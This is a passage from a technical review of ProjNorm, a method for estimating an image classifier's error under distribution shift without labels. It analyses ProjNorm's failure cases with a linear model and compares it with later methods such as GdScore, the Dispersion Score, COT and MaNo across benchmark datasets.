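| Pseudo-labels | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.982 |
| True labels | 0.833 | 0.813 | 0.870 |

It is surprising that having the true labels made the estimate worse, because they are the information we lack when we try to estimate the error.

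The linear theory does not predict this result either. With true labels, fine-tuning produces P̃θ* instead of P̃θ̂. Under the assumptions of Proposition 4.4, including orthogonality, the distance ‖θ̂ − P̃θ*‖ is always √2 times ProjNormLinear, so both versions would have the same R² and ρ. When the equal-length assumption fails, true labels can help. In the earlier example with θ* = (1, b) and σ = 3, increasing b from 0 to 10 raises the loss from 0 to 900. ProjNormLinear² stays at 0.9, while the squared distance with true labels rises from 0.9 to 90.9.

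Yu and colleagues concluded that pseudo-labels are essential, but they did not explain why. Pseudo-labels may matter because they pass on the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier labels most foggy images as airplanes. A network fine-tuned on those labels learns the same mistake, which may move it further from a reference model that learned from correct labels. A network fine-tuned on the true labels isn't trained on the classifier's predictions, so its distance from the reference reflects only the change in the images.

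The effect may be specific to ProjNorm. For the gradient-based score of Xie and colleagues, pseudo-labels worked about as well as true labels on corrupted images but much worse on natural shifts.

### Combining ProjNorm with other methods

Yu and colleagues also asked whether ProjNorm makes the same mistakes as the other methods. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, they fitted a line for each method and recorded the residuals, the differences between the true errors and the line. They then correlated the residuals of each pair of methods.

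The five older methods tended to be wrong on the same test sets, with correlations from 0.65 to 0.98. The correlations were highest among average confidence, entropy and ATC, which are all calculated from the same softmax outputs. ProjNorm's correlations with the five were between −0.19 and 0.05, which is good evidence that it uses different information, at least for this network and task.

Yu and colleagues scaled ProjNorm and ATC to the same standard deviation and averaged them, which should cancel some of the error if the two methods make unrelated mistakes. R² rose only from 0.978 to 0.982, and a rough calculation shows why. ProjNorm alone leaves 2.2% of the variation unexplained and ATC 6.6%. If their errors were uncorrelated, the average would have a quarter of their summed variance, or (2.2% + 6.6%)/4 = 2.2%, no better than ProjNorm alone. The slight negative correlation of −0.19 reduces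 this to about 1.8%, which matches the reported R². Giving ProjNorm more weight would help a little more, but choosing the weights requires labeled shifted data.

### Where the method failed

To test ProjNorm under label shift, Yu and colleagues divided the ordinary CIFAR-100 test images into five sets of 20 classes, ranked from highest to lowest error. ProjNorm usually overestimated the error on these sets and did worse than the existing methods. They attributed this to ProjNorm responding to every difference between two distributions, including differences that make the task easier.

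The linear model has the same flaw. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), θ* = (1, 1), and the only test input is (1, 0). The test loss is zero because training covered this direction, but ProjNormLinear is 1 because the test data lack the other direction. The equal-length assumption rules out this case. In practice, a clinic that sees only the easiest kinds of patients could get a false alarm.

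Yu and colleagues stress-tested the methods on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to make a network misclassify them. They varied the limit on the size of the change and predicted the error on the altered images using each method's line, fitted on CIFAR-10-C. At the largest limit, the network misclassified every image. ProjNorm predicted an error of 28.1%, while the other methods predicted errors below zero because the network was more confident in its wrong answers than it had been on ordinary images.

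ProjNorm had no advantage on the smallest changes. The true error there was 31.4%, but ProjNorm predicted 7.2%, the lowest estimate of any method, while average confidence predicted 19.3%. ProjNorm's estimate peaked at 31.8% for medium-sized changes and then declined, even though the true error kept rising. Over the whole range, its root-mean-square prediction error was about 66 percentage points, compared with 89 for the best of the other methods. It also did better than the others when the changes had been designed for a different network, but it still missed by about 55 points. ProjNorm was more accurate overall than the other methods on this test, but a user could not rely on any of these estimates.

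The linear theory assumes that a single θ* gives the correct answers for both the training and the test data. Adversarial changes break this assumption. If someone changes a training input from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0) but the correct answer remains 1, the model's output falls to 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. ProjNormLinear is still zero, because the changed input points in the same direction as the original.

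**Prediction across datasets.** Users must refit the line for each task because the same score can correspond to very different errors. For ResNet18, a ProjNorm of 2.3 is near the top of the range on CIFAR-10, where errors reach about 80%, but near the bottom on CIFAR-100, among the test sets with the lowest errors. The linear theory gives no reason to expect a common scale, because ProjNormLinear is proportional to the length of θ̂, which differs from task to task.

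## How the method fared in later comparisons

Yu and colleagues tested ProjNorm mostly on artificially corrupted images. Other groups later ran it on more kinds of data to compare it with their own methods. They mostly confirmed the good results on corrupted images, but on some natural shifts ProjNorm predicted error no better than random numbers would.

### Two early rivals

**Agreement-on-the-line.** In 2022, Baek and colleagues proposed a method that starts from a collection of neural networks instead of one. For each pair of networks, it measures how often the two agree on in-distribution data and how often they agree on the shifted data. The method converts these rates with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and plots one against the other. The points often form a straight line, and in that case the networks' accuracies lie close to the same line:

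Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before the shift) + b

Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a user can find a and b from unlabeled data. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement rates gave a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. For a network that is 95% accurate on ordinary images, this line predicts 88.3% accuracy in fog. The line through the networks' true accuracies predicts 87.4%.

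For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10-C, Baek and colleagues measured an R² of 0.974 for their method and 0.973 for ProjNorm. Their method used 29 other trained networks, which many users won't have, but saved checkpoints from a single training run can replace them with some loss of precision. Unlike ProjNorm, it outputs an accuracy directly, without needing labeled shifted data to fit a line. Users can also check whether the agreement rates form a line. On Camelyon17 they did not (R² was 0.23), and the accuracy estimates were off by 5.5 percentage points on average, compared with 11.9 for ATC.

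**The Dispersion Score.** Xie and colleagues proposed this score in 2023. It uses a network's features, which are the numbers the network computes just before its final layer. The method groups the test inputs by predicted class and measures how far the groups' average features lie from the overall average:

Dispersion = log [ Σₖ mₖ‖μₖ − μ‖² / (K − 1) ]

Here mₖ is the number of inputs in group k, μₖ is their average feature vector, and μ is the average over all inputs. Widely separated groups suggest a low error.

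On CIFAR-10-C, Xie and colleagues' Dispersion Score had an average R² of 0.972, compared with 0.947 for ProjNorm, and took about 3% as long. But ProjNorm did better on CIFAR-100-C (0.985 against 0.962), and the two were practically tied on corrupted images from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Xie and colleagues wrote that their score was better by "a meaningful margin", although the R² values they cited come from a separate experiment in which some classes were up to 100 times as common as others.

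The Dispersion Score has a clear advantage on small or incomplete test sets. It worked well with only 50 images, whereas ProjNorm's R² fell sharply as the sample shrank. When the CIFAR-10-C test sets contained only half of the classes, ProjNorm's R² was 0.813 and the Dispersion Score's was 0.942. ProjNorm did better on adversarial examples, with a mean squared error of 0.847 compared with 1.359 for the Dispersion Score. Adversarial changes move images into the wrong groups but keep the groups far apart, so the Dispersion Score stays high.

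### Does distance track error?

Xie and colleagues also objected more generally to estimating error from the distance between two distributions. A shift can be large and still leave the predictions unchanged if it affects only features that the classifier ignores. As evidence, they compared CIFAR-10-C test sets using the Fréchet distance, which depends on the means and covariances of the features. Two test sets were almost equally far from the training data, at 223.4 and 224.0, but the network's accuracy was 61% on one and 47% on the other. They found similar cases with another feature distance, the maximum mean discrepancy.

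This is good evidence against relying on those two distances, but the experiment did not include ProjNorm. With the same network and corruptions, ProjNorm's rank correlation with the error was 0.989, compared with 0.964 for the Fréchet distance. ProjNorm also depends on the classifier's predictions, which it uses as pseudo-labels.

The objection still holds in principle, as ProjNorm's overestimates under label shift showed.

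### GdScore: one gradient instead of a fine-tuning run

The broadest comparison comes from Xie and colleagues' work on GdScore, a method that replaces ProjNorm's fine-tuning with a single gradient calculation. It has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on every test input and record its prediction and confidence.
2. If the confidence is above 0.5, use the prediction as the label. Otherwise, pick a class at random.
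3. Calculate the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights of the network's last layer.
4. Output the size of this gradient, using a norm that gives small entries more influence than the Euclidean norm does:

GdScore = ( Σᵢ |gᵢ|^0.3 )^(1/0.3)

GdScore is based on the idea that a network that handles the test data well needs little adjustment, so its gradient is small. Unlike ProjNorm, it measures only the first step away from the trained classifier.

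For a single input with features z, the gradient for the weights of class k is (pₖ − 1{k = label}) z, where pₖ is the softmax output. If the label is the model's own prediction, the factor for that class is −0.01 at a confidence of 0.99 and −0.4 at a confidence of 0.6. A confident mistake therefore adds almost nothing to GdScore, a weakness it shares with average confidence. The random labels increase the gradient for inputs on which the model's confidence is below 0.5. They are never used with two classes, as in Camelyon17, because the higher of two probabilities is always at least 0.5.

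Xie and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the last layer. For two settings c and c′ of its weights, the test losses satisfy

|L(c′) − L(c)| ≤ max(‖∇L(c)‖ₚ, ‖∇L(c′)‖ₚ) · ‖c′ − c‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

This limits how much the loss can change when the weights change, but it doesn't show how high the loss is. It also requires true labels and p ≥ 1, whereas the method uses pseudo-labels and p = 0.3. The support for GdScore is therefore mainly experimental.

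Some of those results bear on ProjNorm's design, because they show that this kind of score needs neither the full parameter vector nor a long training run. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10-C, the gradient of the last layer alone gave an R² of 0.986, compared with 0.983 for the gradient of the whole network. Training for more epochs before measuring the gradient made the estimates gradually worse.

### Results on eleven datasets

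Xie and colleagues compared GdScore with ProjNorm and seven other methods on eleven datasets, using ResNet18, ResNet50 and a wide 50-layer network. These are the average R² values for nine of the datasets:

| Type of shift | Dataset | Average confidence | ProjNorm | GdScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | CIFAR-10 | 0.916 | 0.947 | 0.970 |
| Corruption | CIFAR-100 | 0.936 | 0.985 | 0.991 |
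| Corruption | ImageNet | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| Subpopulation | Entity-13 | 0.817 | 0.949 | 0.966 |
| Subpopulation | Entity-30 | 0.781 | 0.949 | 0.959 |
| Subpopulation | Living-17 | 0.907 | 0.913 | 0.930 |
| Natural | Office-31 | 0.493 | 0.162 | 0.608 |
| Natural | Office-Home | 0.768 | 0.135 | 0.837 |
| Natural | Camelyon17 | 0.944 | 0.737 | 0.998 |

For Entity-13, the table above gives the mean of ProjNorm's results with the three networks (0.952, 0.944 and 0.950). The published average is 0.839, which is the mean of the Dispersion Score's results, so the two averages were probably swapped.

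On corrupted images, ProjNorm did about as well as in the original experiments. GdScore did slightly better with much less computation. On ImageNet, ProjNorm had no advantage even over average confidence.

The subpopulation datasets group ImageNet's classes into broader categories (Entity-13, for example, has 13). They are meant to test a network on unfamiliar members of a category, such as huskies when the training data contained only golden retrievers. But Xie and colleagues built these test sets from corrupted ImageNet images, and the sets differ in the type and severity of corruption. ProjNorm's good results here are therefore mainly further evidence that it works on corrupted images, rather than on new subpopulations.

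### What the collapse on natural shifts means

Office-31 contains pictures of office objects from three sources, or domains: Amazon product pages, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Office-Home has four domains, including clip art and ordinary photographs. ProjNorm's R² was 0.162 on Office-31 and 0.135 on Office-Home. Both scores come from very few test sets, so they are weak evidence that the method failed completely.

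We can work out the number of test sets from the published rank correlations. With six test sets and no ties, ρ must equal 1 − D/35 for some even number D. ProjNorm's values on Office-31, about 0.43 and 0.14, fit this formula with D = 20 and D = 30. Three domains also give six pairs in which a model trains on one domain and is tested on another. The Office-Home values fit twelve test sets, the number of such pairs among four domains. On Camelyon17, every rank correlation is 0.5 or 1 in absolute value, as it must be with three test sets.

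If we assigned scores to n test sets at random, R² would average 1/(n − 1). That is 0.2 for six test sets, 0.09 for twelve and 0.5 for three. ProjNorm's results on Office-31 and Office-Home are therefore close to what random scores would give. Its 0.737 on Camelyon17 is somewhat higher than the random average, but three points are too few to conclude much.

Another problem with the two Office datasets is that parameter distances may not be comparable between classifiers. Xie and colleagues trained a separate network on every domain, so the six points for Office-31 come from three classifiers and the twelve for Office-Home come from four. Suppose classifier A has ProjNorm scores of 1.0 and 1.2 on test sets with errors of 10% and 30%, and classifier B has scores of 2.0 and 2.2 on test sets with the same errors. ProjNorm ranks each classifier's test sets correctly, but R² for all four points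 together is only 0.04.

The linear theory predicts such differences in scale, because the score scales with the length of θ̂. Xie and colleagues describe the reference model as the pre-trained model itself and list ProjNorm as needing no training data, which suggests that they measured distances from the original classifier. Yu and colleagues found this version harmless on CIFAR-10, but all their test sets for a given network shared one classifier. With several classifiers, the distance also reflects how far each one moved during its own training, which could add to the differences in scale.

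The Dispersion Score provides some indirect evidence for this explanation. Its average R² on Office-Home was 0.853 when Xie and colleagues normalized the features, which puts different networks on a more similar scale. In the GdScore comparison, which gives the score's formula without normalization, the average was 0.431.

But differences in scale can't fully explain the poor results on these datasets, because the disagreement rate between two models always lies between 0 and 1, and its R² was even lower than ProjNorm's, at 0.006 on Office-31 and 0.071 on Office-Home. Small samples may also have hurt ProjNorm on Office-31, where two of the three domains have fewer than 1,000 images, but they are less likely to explain its result on Office-Home, where every domain has more than 2,000.

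These experiments are good evidence that users shouldn't compare ProjNorm scores between classifiers trained on different data, but weak evidence about its intended use, comparing test sets for a single classifier. Office-31 has only two test sets per classifier, and a line through two points always fits perfectly, so its results can't settle whether ProjNorm works for that purpose. The satellite image results in Yu and colleagues' ICML paper remain the main evidence for ProjNorm on natural shifts.

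### The return of output-based methods

Two later methods use little more than the model's outputs but achieved higher R² than ProjNorm on corrupted images.

**Confidence Optimal Transport (COT).** Lu and colleagues assume that each class is as common in the test data as in the training data. COT assigns a label to every softmax output so that the labels have these frequencies and lie as close to the outputs as possible. The average distance is the predicted error. For example, suppose two classes are equally common and a model gives the output (0.9, 0.1) for all four test inputs. The average confidence is 90%, which implies an error of 10%. COT must assign two of the inputs to the second class, at a distance of 0.9 each, so it predicts an error of (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 50%.

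Lu and colleagues also tested ProjNorm themselves. With ResNet18 and ResNet50, its R² was between 0.936 and 0.982, in line with other results. With VGG11, it was only 0.756 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.653 on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 0.891 and 0.953 in the original experiments. Most of the other methods also did worse on VGG11, so the low scores may be partly due to how the network was trained. COT's R² was at least 0.992 in all six cases.

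COT's weakness is its assumption about class frequencies. On a set of online comments with label shift, a thresholded variant of COT overestimated the error. Its estimates were off by 4.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 for average confidence.

**MaNo.** Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, proposed a score that needs no assumption about class frequencies. It converts the network's raw outputs into positive numbers qⱼₖ that sum to 1 for each input j, and then combines them:

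MaNo = ( (1/(mK)) Σⱼ Σₖ qⱼₖ⁴ )^(1/4)

The score is high when the network puts most of the weight on one class. When the network seems confident overall, MaNo uses the ordinary softmax, which is proportional to e^q for a raw output q. Otherwise it replaces e^q with 1 + q + q²/2, which grows more slowly and so amplifies errors in the raw outputs less. With ResNet18 on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, this replacement raised R² from 0.541 to 0.827. MaNo chooses between the two functions using a fixed threshold, which Xie and colleagues list as a limitation.

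MaNo's average R² was 0.996 on both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, and 0.854 on Office-Home. On DomainNet, another collection of images in different styles, it was 0.899, compared with 0.234 for ProjNorm. The MaNo paper's ProjNorm results are identical to those in the GdScore and Dispersion Score papers on the datasets they share. The three papers have the same first author and evidently use the same measurements, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation of the results.

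The success of COT and MaNo weakens the practical case for ProjNorm. In the linear model, no output-based method can detect the missing directions. On corrupted images, however, the outputs of real networks evidently contain nearly all the information needed to predict the error, though the methods available in 2022 did not fully use it.

Xie and colleagues also tested whether a line fitted to one set of shifts holds for another, which matters for any score that must be converted into a percentage. They fitted lines on ImageNet-C and used them to predict accuracy on newly collected images with ten different corruptions. In this test, which did not include ProjNorm, MaNo's points stayed close to its line, but average confidence and the Dispersion Score followed a different trend on the new images.
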